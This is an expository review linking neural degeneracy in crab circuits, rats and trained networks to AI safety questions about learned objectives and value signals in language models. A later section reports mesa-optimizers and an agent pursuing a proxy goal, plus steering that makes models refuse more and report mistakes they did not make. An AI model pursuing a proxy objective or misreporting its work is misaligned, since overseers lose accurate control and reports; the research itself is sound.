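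If the circuits that weigh food against water are degenerate, two animals could make the same choices with quite different connection strengths, and a researcher looking for a setting common to both might not find one.

### Twenty million simulated stomach circuits

The best-known evidence for degeneracy comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two, LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, LP rebounds and fires, and PY does the same slightly later.

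Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron of each kind and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. The versions differed in their membrane conductances, which determine how easily each type of electrical current crosses the cell membrane. Each synapse had one of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, except that the three synapses onto PY had six possible strengths. The researchers simulated every combination:

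5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

They first checked whether the three neurons burst in the right order, and 4,047,375 circuits (20%) passed. For a stricter test, they used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Only 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) were within the normal range on all 15.

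These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits. That synapse is also weak in real animals, which gives the model some support.

The normal ranges were wide enough that two circuits could both pass and still produce noticeably different rhythms. A cycle, for example, could last from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and searched for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. This gave groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Within each group, most synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

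About 44 of every 45 circuits failed the strict test, so the parameters still matter. Synapse strengths that worked with one set of neurons could fail with another. In one such circuit, LP fired steadily while the other two neurons were silent, and in another, the bursts came in the wrong order.

A simulation can show which settings could work, but not which ones animals have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examine the conclusion that real circuits vary this much. Prinz and colleagues note that a real circuit must keep working when chemical signals alter its neurons and synapses, which might rule out many of the settings that worked in simulation.

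Later models include some of this chemical influence. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) added a current that these chemicals control and generated 100 different circuits with similar output. As the title indicates, the rhythm withstood changes in synapses better than changes in the neurons' own conductances. In the leech's heartbeat circuit, however, *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* (2019) attributes differences in timing between individuals mainly to synapses. The two results are compatible if changes in synapses shift the timing of the bursts without stopping the rhythm.

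### Why an average circuit can fail

Researchers often average measurements from several animals and treat the result as typical. Suppose a circuit works only if two of its parameters, x and y, multiply to 4. One animal has x = 1 and y = 4, another has x = 4 and y = 1, and both circuits work. A circuit with the average values, x = 2.5 and y = 2.5, fails because their product is 6.25. Averaging hides the fact that a high value of one parameter makes up for a low value of the other.

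Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, used a realistic model of a single neuron to show that averaging the parameters of neurons that behave alike can produce a neuron that behaves differently. They built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances and picked out the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. When they built another 500 neurons with conductances within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike per burst.

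A neuron fires only once if it lacks either the sodium current to start a second spike or the potassium current to reset the membrane after the first. One single-spike neuron had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), while another had 50 and 100. The averages for all 164 single-spike neurons were 283 and 38, and a neuron with those values has enough of both currents to fire extra spikes. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes per burst. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several parameters in the same animal and plotting them against one another, because separate plots of each conductance gave no sign of the problem.

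In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, Marder (2023) warns of a similar error with brain scans. If some people use one brain area for a task and the rest use another, the average scan will show activity in both areas, although nobody used both. A group result can hide such differences in the striatal scans of Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek too, because activity tended to match each person's own way of choosing.

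### Heat and acid expose hidden differences

Measurements in crabs confirm that parameters vary widely. Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs, and the highest values were 3.1, 4.0 and 2.9 times the lowest. Marder reports two- to sixfold differences between animals for a given parameter. Some of this variation could be measurement error, but *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022) notes that the conductances correlate well with the activity of the genes for the corresponding channels, a correlation that random measurement error would not produce.

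Circuits with different parameters may behave alike only within a limited range of conditions. In the example, suppose that warming the animals adds 1 to x. The circuit with x = 1 and y = 4 now gives 2 × 4 = 8, far above the target of 4, while the one with x = 4 and y = 1 gives 5 × 1 = 5, which is much closer to it.

In real circuits too, heat speeds up some channel proteins more than others. Marder reports that when her laboratory warmed crab ganglia from 7°C to 23°C, the rhythm became faster, but the bursts kept their order and relative timing in virtually every animal. At higher temperatures the rhythm became irregular and then broke down, differently in each animal. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (2019) found similar variation in living crabs, whose heart rhythms became irregular at different temperatures and recovered in different ways.

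An animal's history can also leave differences that don't show under normal conditions. At 11°C, the laboratory's usual temperature, ganglia from crabs tested in 2006, 2012, 2016 and 2021 all looked normal. By 31°C, those from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a strong rhythm. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (2015) reports that after the unusually warm winter of 2011–12, the rhythm lasted until 36–37°C.

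Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, varied acidity instead. They exposed stomach ganglia from 15 crabs to pH levels that changed in steps from the normal 7.8 down to 5.5 and up to 10.4. The rhythm generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8, but at the extremes the ganglia differed from one another. Two became weak or silent at pH 5.5. At 10.4, one of these two had a slow, weak rhythm and the other had a strong one.

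Marder and Haley's team attribute these differences to the ganglia's different conductances. The models predict this, but the team inferred the link, because they recorded the neurons' activity under stress and didn't measure the conductances behind it. The ganglia also differed somewhat at normal acidity, so some differences were visible without stress. A stress test may also miss some differences. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) studied a model neuron in which different sets of conductances produced equivalent sequences of changes in activity.

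### Rats that solve one task in different ways

The stomach circuit repeats one pattern, so these findings may not apply to circuits that make decisions. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for individual differences in rats doing a task modelled on one Mante and colleagues gave to monkeys. Each rat heard 1.3 seconds of brief sounds, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. In one context, the rat had to turn towards the side that played more sounds. In the other, it had to turn right if most were high and left if most were low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven rats. Silencing one of these areas, the frontal orienting fields, impaired performance in three rats.

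In a network like the one that Mante and colleagues analysed, a sound that pushes activity by a along the line between the two choices and by b away from it produces a total movement of

a + k × b

where k depends on the feedback that returns activity to the line. Relevant sounds must cause more movement than irrelevant ones. Pagan and colleagues showed mathematically that a circuit of this type can achieve this by changing k, a or b, or by a combination of the three. The table uses invented numbers.

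| What depends on context | Sound is relevant | Sound is irrelevant | Difference right after the sound | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (k) | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |
| Push along the line (a) | 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Push away from the line (b) | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |

All three circuits reach the same result, but only a change in *a* separates relevant from irrelevant sounds immediately. The other two need time for the feedback to act. Although all the rats performed well, their neurons separated the sounds quickly in some cases and gradually in others, and the speed could differ between location and pitch within the same rat.

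These differences should also affect behaviour. If the separation is gradual, a sound just before the decision will influence the choice about equally whether or not it is relevant, because the feedback has had no time to act on it. Pagan and colleagues estimated the speed of separation from the rats' neurons and, independently, from their choices, using sounds from different halves of the trial. The estimates were correlated, as the theory predicted, with a coefficient of 0.73. This is persuasive evidence that the differences between rats are real, although it comes from only seven animals.

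The timing can't show whether the feedback or the push away from the line changed. The recordings also didn't measure synapses. The experiment therefore shows that rats can perform a task equally well with different computations, while the crab measurements concern different parameters that produce the same rhythm.

Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 artificial networks on the task. Most relied mainly on changing the feedback, as Mante and colleagues had proposed for the brain. But the researchers could design networks that used any mixture of the three methods, and the average activity of all these networks resembled that of the animals. A trained network may therefore solve the task differently from a brain even when their activity looks similar.

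### When removing a part changes nothing

Researchers can learn little about what a circuit does from the value of a single parameter. In the example, x = 1 is right if y is 4 and wrong if y is 1. A complete list of parameters would be enough in principle, because researchers could use it to simulate the circuit on a computer, as Prinz and colleagues did. No such list exists for a mammal's decision circuits, and comparing the parameters of several working circuits may not reveal a value they all need.

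Degeneracy also makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove or silence part of the brain. Suppose an animal chooses correctly only if two pathways together supply at least 4 units of input to a later area. In one animal they supply 5 and 3 units, and in another they supply 3 and 5. Silencing the first pathway leaves the first animal with 3 units, so it fails, but leaves the second with 5, so it still chooses correctly. Someone who tested only the second animal might conclude that the pathway plays no part, although it normally supplies 3 of the 8 units. Averaging the two animals' results would show a partial deficit, although one animal fails and the other is unimpaired.

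Some of the simulated stomach circuits that passed the strict test had synapses with zero strength, but an animal may still need those synapses. Prinz and colleagues cite earlier work in which seemingly unnecessary synapses kept the rhythm regular when the neurons would have fired chaotically on their own. Their simulations couldn't show this effect because all their model neurons were regular in isolation.

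Degeneracy might explain why laboratories disagree about which parts of a circuit matter. Experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar experiences distinct, have produced conflicting results about the roles of different local neurons. In simulations reported in *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025), networks with different wiring separated similar inputs about equally well. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, found that deleting some connection patterns in trained artificial networks had little effect while deleting others was disastrous, and that the patterns that mattered varied between networks.

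The rats that kept choosing normally when researchers silenced their OFC might likewise have relied on another circuit. But silencing a region that plays no part in the task would also have no effect, so the result alone doesn't establish degeneracy. Researchers could test for degeneracy by silencing the likely alternative circuit at the same time, or by making the task harder.

### What working circuits have in common

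The simulated stomach circuits that passed the strict test had widely varying parameters, but their bursts followed the same order with similar timing. Researchers can therefore often identify a function from a circuit's *dynamics*, or how its activity changes over time. The rats also shared some dynamics. In six of the seven, activity moved towards a choice in almost the same direction in both contexts, regardless of how the circuit selected the relevant sounds.

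Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared dynamics and parameters in 3,400 artificial networks. They trained 50 networks from different random starting points on each of four tasks, such as remembering the latest input or keeping track of a position, and repeated this under various conditions. To compare the dynamics of two networks, they fitted each with a rule that predicts its next state from its current one, then measured how far the rules differed after rotating or reflecting one to best match the other. They compared connection strengths after matching up the units as closely as possible.

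Harder versions of the tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their connection strengths more different. Huang and colleagues reason that fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a harder task. Evidently, many settings of the connections can still produce those dynamics. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and connection strengths.

Networks with similar dynamics on a familiar task can still behave differently under other conditions. When Huang and colleagues made networks change their internal features more during training, the dynamics became more alike across networks, but performance varied more on trials longer than those used in training. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) also found that testing networks outside their training range exposed differences between them, much as heat did in crabs.

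Some features of a network's dynamics may also be accidents of one training run. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal solutions to the same task and recommends checking which features recur across independent runs. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) found that when networks solved a memory task with little activity, their largest patterns of activity were mostly separate from those that determined the output. A researcher who recorded only the largest patterns could describe such a network's dynamics accurately but miss the part that controls its behaviour.

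## Whether pressure to generalize produces shared codes in trained networks

The main argument that learning systems should develop centralized objectives is based on the need to generalize. A system that meets many situations can learn a separate habit for each, or it can represent each goal once and reuse it, which takes less learning and also works in new situations. This is hard to test in animals because training them on even a few tasks takes a long time, but researchers can train one artificial network on many tasks and examine its internal representations.

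### Counting rules and parts

Suppose a system pursues 20 goals in 10 contexts. It needs 200 rules if it learns a separate one for each goal in each context, but only 30 reusable parts if it can combine one for each goal with one for each context. The review *Cognitive Control* illustrates such reuse with making coffee and making tea, which share some steps.

Reusable parts also let a system handle pairings of goal and context that were not in its training. If training includes only 60 of the 200 pairings, a system with a separate rule for each pairing has no rule for the other 140. A system with reusable parts can handle all 200, as long as the 60 include every goal and context in enough combinations to separate their effects.

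The argument makes three assumptions. The contexts have to share structure, because every pairing that can't be predicted correctly from its parts needs its own rule. With 170 such exceptions, the total number of rules is back to 200. New pairings also have to occur, or a system that has memorized the familiar ones will do just as well. Training also has to favour the solution with fewer rules, even though a network with tens of thousands of connections may have room for all 200.

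Even if all this holds, 20 of the 30 parts are still separate goals. The argument gives reason to expect that a system will represent seeking water the same way wherever it is, but not that it will have a single objective behind water, food and safety, or a scale for comparing them. That needs a further argument, such as that a common currency reduces the number of pairwise preferences the system needs.

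### Networks trained on many tasks

In 2019, researchers trained a single recurrent network on 20 related tasks of the kind used with monkeys. Its units formed clusters, and switching off a cluster impaired only the tasks that shared a particular computation. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo investigated why, using networks trained on 15 such tasks (*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, 2024). Two of the tasks required the network to remember the direction of a stimulus and respond later, in the same direction for one task and the opposite direction for the other. The network also received an input identifying the current task.

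The networks reused what Driscoll and colleagues call *dynamical motifs*, patterns of activity that each carry out one step of a task. For instance, a network remembered a direction using a ring of nearly stable states, one for each direction. The stimulus pushed activity to a point on the ring, where the activity stayed after the stimulus ended. The network used the same ring for several tasks that required remembering a direction.

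Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so small networks probably don't share them only because they have too few units. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the sharing reflects the overlapping structure of the tasks, and perhaps the way training adjusts connections in small steps. A few tasks with unusual demands, such as responding immediately if two stimuli matched, had their own motifs.

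To test a new pairing, they also trained networks on other tasks, froze the connections between units, and then taught the networks the remember-and-reverse task by adjusting only the input that identified it. In a network of 256 units, this means changing 256 numbers and leaving 65,536 connections unchanged. Networks that had already learned one task with the reversal and another with the memory step did about as well as those trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction, or had no earlier training, learned more slowly or failed. This is good evidence for the counting argument, but the reusable parts are steps in a task rather than goals.

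Some of the networks in the 2019 experiment seemed to have no clusters at all. Their units could take negative as well as positive values, and most units took part in most tasks. The tasks could still have been separate in a less obvious way. Suppose task A contributes a to the activity of both units in a small network, while task B adds b to the first and subtracts it from the second:

unit 1 = a + b, unit 2 = a − b

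Switching off either unit disrupts both tasks. But the two units sum to 2a and differ by 2b, so removing their sum from the activity abolishes task A and leaves task B intact.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions in networks trained on 11 of the tasks. They compared responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with reporting which of two stimuli was stronger, two tasks that share no computation. Their index measures how far each of two removals harms one task and spares the other. In networks whose units could take negative values, the index was 0 when they removed groups of units and 0.37 when they removed directions like the sum. It rose to 0.47 when the directions didn't have to be at right angles. In networks whose units were always positive, removing groups of units gave 0.59. A researcher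 who looked for goals one unit at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that they were inseparable.

### Reuse in monkeys and mice

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for the same kind of reuse in two monkeys. The monkeys saw objects that varied in colour and shape. In one task they judged the shape and answered by looking along one diagonal of the screen. In a second they judged the colour and answered along the other diagonal. A third task combined the colour judgement with the diagonal from the shape task.

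In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained on colour in one colour task also worked in the other, even though the two tasks required different eye movements. A decoder for eye movements transferred between the two tasks that used the same diagonal. In the combined task, activity in the shared colour code predicted activity in the shared movement code a moment later. The brain therefore seems to link the same two codes differently depending on the task. Colour decoders transferred less well in three other cortical areas and not at all in the striatum.

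The monkeys had practised all three tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have assembled the combined task from the other two without practising it. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) found a similar kind of reuse in mice, but within a single task.

### Tasks with and without shared structure

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, tested the assumption that contexts share structure. Their stimuli varied in five underlying features, as berries vary in colour and shape. The network received these features in scrambled form, so a rule learned on half the stimuli mostly failed on the other half. It then learned several tasks at once, each dividing the stimuli into two classes by a different weighted mix of the features.

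To test whether the network had undone the scrambling, the researchers applied much the same cross-condition test that Bernardi and colleagues used on monkeys. Once the network had learned eight tasks, a decoder trained on half of the stimuli was over 90% accurate on the other half. Reaching that accuracy took 14 tasks when each task covered only some of the stimuli, as a context-bound task would. After training on a single task, the network kept little information except the answer to that task, much as the prefrontal code of macaques learning the XOR rule narrowed towards the information that predicted reward.

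The explanation is a version of the counting argument. With P tasks and D features, the correct answers vary along roughly

min(P, D)

independent directions. Fifteen tasks based on five features therefore need only about five directions, and the network can serve all the tasks by representing the features themselves. Johnston and Fusi also tried arbitrary tasks, in which they cut the range of stimuli into blocks and assigned each block to a class at random. Fifteen of these need about 15 directions, because the answer to one says little about the answer to another. Networks trained only on arbitrary tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code for the features. But networks that learned 15 structured tasks kept one even when they had to learn more than 45 arbitrary tasks as well. Shared structure therefore matters, but not every task has to have it.

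Each task in this experiment resembles a separate goal, such as finding ripe berries or avoiding poisonous ones. With more goals, the shared layer came to represent facts about the stimuli that were useful for any of the goals, rather than a general goal. The network then computed each task's answer from those facts.

More recent work by the same researchers suggests that shared codes aren't always best. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) found that networks develop modules, or specialized groups of units, for context-dependent behaviour only when their input varies along few dimensions. Networks with modules learned related tasks quickly, while networks without them were better at learning unrelated ones. The better design therefore depends on what the system will have to learn next, which can't be fully predicted from its training on past tasks.

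### One task, two kinds of code

Training doesn't reliably favour the more economical code either. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in another. The networks differed only in the strength of their random initial connections. The table shows, in simplified form, how each kind of network represents a blob at horizontal position 2 and vertical position 3.

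| Connections before training | Horizontal position matters | Vertical position matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Weak | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |

Both kinds of network solved the task. Those that started with strong connections kept most of the information in both contexts, spread over many dimensions, and mainly learned how to read it out. They learned up to ten times faster than those that started with weak connections, which suppressed the irrelevant position and put the two relevant ones on separate axes. The networks with weak initial connections were less affected by noise. The initial connection strength therefore determined the kind of code, although the task and the training method were the same.

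Flesch and colleagues then scanned people who judged pictures of trees by leaf density in one context and branch density in another. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and two other frontal and parietal areas resembled activity in the networks with weak initial connections. A decoder trained on a feature when it was relevant could still read that feature from the early visual cortex when it was irrelevant, but not reliably from the three frontal and parietal areas. Mante and colleagues' recordings from two monkeys strongly supported separate axes in only one of the animals.

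The prefrontal code for each feature of the trees was therefore largely specific to one context, while Tafazoli's monkeys had a prefrontal code for colour that was shared across tasks. These results may be compatible. Colour was relevant in two of the monkeys' tasks, but each feature of the trees was relevant in only one context, so there was less reason for contexts to share a code for it.

### Shared skills and shared objectives

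Most of the multi-task results concern skills, such as remembering a direction or judging a colour, rather than objectives. Tasks with different objectives can share a skill, just as a taxi driver uses the same knowledge of the streets to reach whatever destination each passenger chooses.

*Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains one policy that takes the current situation and a goal as separate inputs, so the designer can change the goal without retraining. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, proposed describing a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every state. In a corridor of four cells, a goal in the third cell becomes (2, 1, 0, 1), counted in steps, and one in the fourth becomes (3, 2, 1, 0). They reported that this improved performance on 20 navigation and object-handling tasks.

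Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much it helps to describe goals by distances. In simulated mazes, they calculated the exact distances and gave these to the policy instead of the learned ones. With one learning method, average success across five tasks was 48% with exact distances and 51% with learned distances. They then added so much noise that the order of distant goals was roughly reversed. Success in a large maze fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Each goal kept the same noisy description throughout training, so the policy could presumably still tell the goals apart.

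Describing the agent's own position more distinctly made a much larger difference, raising success in the large maze from 32% to 84%. The policy evidently needed information about which goal it had, but most of the difficulty was in reaching that goal. Better performance on many goals is therefore weak evidence that a system represents goals well.

The five tasks that Battista and colleagues gave their economic-choice networks come closer to sharing an objective, because all of them required choosing the more valuable option. When rewards were uncertain, the networks behaved as if each probability p were p^γ. A 50% chance would count as about 57% with γ = 0.8 and about 44% with γ = 1.2. The exponent varied between networks, roughly from 0.8 to 1.2, but was consistent across tasks within a network. Training did not reward these distortions, so their consistency suggests that each network used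 one valuation process for all its tasks.

But these networks were trained with a common scale already in place, so they show that a system can reuse one objective across tasks, not that learning to generalize combines several objectives into one.

### A separate module for each need

An agent with several needs may do better with a separate learner for each need than with one learner for all of them. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to keep several bodily stores near their ideal levels (*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*). One kind of agent learned from a single reward that combined all the needs. The other had a separate learner for each need and chose the action with the highest total value across them. The second kind learned faster and adapted better when the world changed.

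As a simplified example, suppose a place provides food worth 3 and water worth 5, and a single learner has stored a value of 8 for going there. If the water dries up, the next visit brings 5 less than expected, but this error doesn't show which need went unmet. In a modular agent, the water learner lowers its estimate from 5 to 0, and the food learner's estimate of 3 remains correct. Conflict between needs can also help an agent explore. An unmet need for water draws it away from a reliable food source, and it may discover something useful on the way.

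This counts against the idea that a single learner is always more efficient. But although the modular agents kept their knowledge of each need separate, they chose by adding up the values from their different modules, which only makes sense if those values are on a common scale, or common currency. The partial prediction errors that Daw, Witten and colleagues proposed for dopamine neurons are similar in that separate pieces of learning add up to one total.

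### One learned objective or many

Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether training will give advanced systems a single objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered whether a trained network might itself become an optimizer, searching through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. Their reasoning resembles the counting argument, because one search procedure with one objective can replace a long list of memorized responses. They expected mesa-optimizers to be more likely when the environment is varied and training favours simple solutions.

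The objective an agent learns can differ from the one used to train it. Suppose developers reward an agent for leaving mazes in which the exit is always green. An agent that learned to seek green objects would earn as much reward during training as one that learned to seek the exit, but in a maze with a green wall and a red exit, it would head for the wall.

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), predicts many smaller objectives instead. In this theory, reward strengthens the computations that were active when the agent obtained it, and their links to the circumstances. This produces *shards*, each of which influences decisions when something in the situation activates it. An agent might seek water strongly when it sees a spout and hardly consider it elsewhere. The theory doesn't reduce behaviour to fixed habits, because shards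 can also compete or cooperate when the agent makes plans.

The two views make different predictions about trade-offs. Suppose an agent gives up two units of food for one of water. If it has a single objective, this exchange rate should stay the same when only the cues change, such as whether the spout is visible. If it has shards, the rate should shift towards whatever the cues activate. The test isn't decisive, because cues might also change how much attention the agent pays to each reward, and this can alter choices even when there is a common scale, as in Sripada's example of the job candidates.

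The multi-task experiments don't settle this dispute, because either several shards or an optimizer with one objective could use the same memory ring. The tasks in Driscoll's networks had correct answers, and training reduced an error measured outside the network, so explaining the network's behavior didn't require finding an objective inside it. More direct evidence would have to come from signals for value itself, such as the value directions that researchers have looked for in language models.

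### How far the comparison with brains goes

Both sides can cite the brain, where many needs share one body and some neurons seem to value different kinds of goods on one scale. But unlike trained networks, animals start with evolved circuits for hunger and thirst, so separate circuits for these needs don't show that learning tends to keep objectives apart.

Animals also have to compare bodily needs when they conflict, a pressure that most networks lack. Moneta and colleagues note that internal states such as tiredness alter both choices and the values represented in the brain. A network trained on a fixed set of tasks has no such changing needs unless its designers simulate them, as Dulberg and colleagues did. If a common currency evolved to settle conflicts between needs, a network without such conflicts might not develop one.

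Brains also differ from trained networks in their physical layout. Long connections take up space and use energy, which favors interaction between nearby neurons. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* attributes the brain's division into large regions to such constraints, although the networks in that study developed smaller modules without them. The location of a value signal may therefore reflect these physical constraints, while separation within a region may depend more on the task.

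Networks also have easier access to some information. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* notes that they usually train on far more data than people do and often receive an unambiguous signal of the context. Driscoll's networks had a separate input for every task, and Flesch's had one for each context. Tafazoli's monkeys, which had no such cue, noticed quickly when the direction of the answers changed but needed dozens of trials of feedback to learn whether colour or shape now mattered. An input that identifies the task also marks where one context ends and another begins. The counting argument assumes this division, but an animal, or an AI system working outside its training tasks, has to discover it.

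## Value signals found inside language models

Researchers can record all of a language model's internal activity and rerun the same input with one signal changed, neither of which neuroscientists can do with a whole brain. In 2026, several groups looked for signals of value in these models. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*, in which each number is the activity of one unit.

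*Probing* is decoding applied to a model's hidden states. *Steering* means adding activity along a chosen direction while the model runs. *Ablation* means removing a direction, or setting chosen units to zero.

Suppose a hidden state has two units with values (3, 1), and a probe reads the first unit as the model's preference for a task, giving 3. Steering by 2 along that direction changes the state to (5, 1), and ablating the direction changes it to (0, 1). If the model uses this signal to choose, steering should make it pick the task more often, and ablation should stop the signal from influencing its choice.

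### Units that predict a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so without discounting, the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct.

They trained a probe to predict this value from one layer's hidden state. They then removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with the units it weighted least. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the units as with all of them, even before the model had written any of its answer. Predictions at that stage were only moderately accurate but improved by the end of the answer. A few units are therefore enough to predict success, though the others may carry the same information.

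Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model depends on these units by zeroing the top 1% in a single layer and giving the model a set of mathematics problems. The unaltered model solves 75.2% of the problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without the top 1% of value units | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

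Zeroing the units that best predicted the next token did not reduce accuracy. Zeroing the units picked by a standard method for finding important units did, but accuracy still averaged 65.8% across the four layers. In layer 2, zeroing the value units also cut accuracy on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 percentage points. Recall of facts hardly changed, rising by 3.6 points on one test and falling by 3.0 on another.

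Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are specifically related to reward, but general damage could produce a similar pattern. If the damage gave the model a 5% chance of going wrong at each step, it would get through a 20-step solution only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), but would still recall a fact in one step 95% of the time.

The researchers call their evidence preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different units. The chosen units might also overlap with those that have unusually large activity, and zeroing such units could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent.

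They also found units that track changes in the chance of success, and named them dopamine neurons. They measured these changes by having the model finish its answer many times from the end of each paragraph. If 30% of attempts succeed when started before a paragraph and 80% when started after it, the prediction error is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. One unit's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. These units may help the model change course, but its connections don't change while it writes an answer, so the units can't strengthen them as dopamine does in the standard theory.

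### A maze with neutral symbols

Training a model on mathematics rewards it for things that its training text already describes as good, such as being correct. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to remove such associations by training language models to move through a maze of emojis chosen to have no positive or negative meaning. Landing on one emoji gave a large reward, another a large penalty, and a third a very small penalty. The model received a text description of the neighbouring squares and replied with a compass direction.

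The researchers averaged the hidden states for moves that led to the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average for all other moves. They did the same for the punished emoji. After training, the two directions were nearly opposite, so they formed a single axis.

Steering along this axis affected tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering towards the punished end made the models refuse more requests, express less confidence in their answers and backtrack excessively, interrupting sound reasoning to report mistakes they hadn't made. Steering towards the rewarded end had the opposite effects.

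The same directions also worked in models that hadn't been trained on the maze. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov conclude that training connected the maze to an axis the models already had. They interpret this axis as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. The effects largely persisted when they replaced reward training with supervised training, in which a model learns from examples, so recruiting the axis doesn't require learning from reward.

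A replication in progress by Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, suggests that the two directions become opposed only once a model has mastered the maze. Africa measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the later layers, it was −0.54 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and −0.86 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Early in the larger model's training, it was +0.15. It was +0.09 in a Llama model that never mastered the maze, but the difference in model family could also explain that result.

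### Confidence in the current approach

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal of whether a model's current strategy is likely to work. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the assistant has discovered the rule, every paragraph it writes satisfies it. In the first paragraph after the discovery, they compared the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model before and after the point where the text satisfied the rule. The average difference is their value axis.

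Outside this game, on competition mathematics problems, activity along the axis was also higher when the model was confident in its answer, and it dropped just before the model changed its approach. Steering upwards made the model backtrack less, and steering downwards made it backtrack more. In programming tasks, steering upwards made the model write shorter code with fewer explanatory comments.

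Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the axis also represents a model's preferences. They trained 50 copies of the model to choose one particular word from lists, a different word for each copy. When the word appeared in the model's own answer, the axis ranked it above the alternatives on 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. The researchers didn't see the same increase when the word appeared among the options in the user's message, and steering an option upwards there did not make the model pick it more often.

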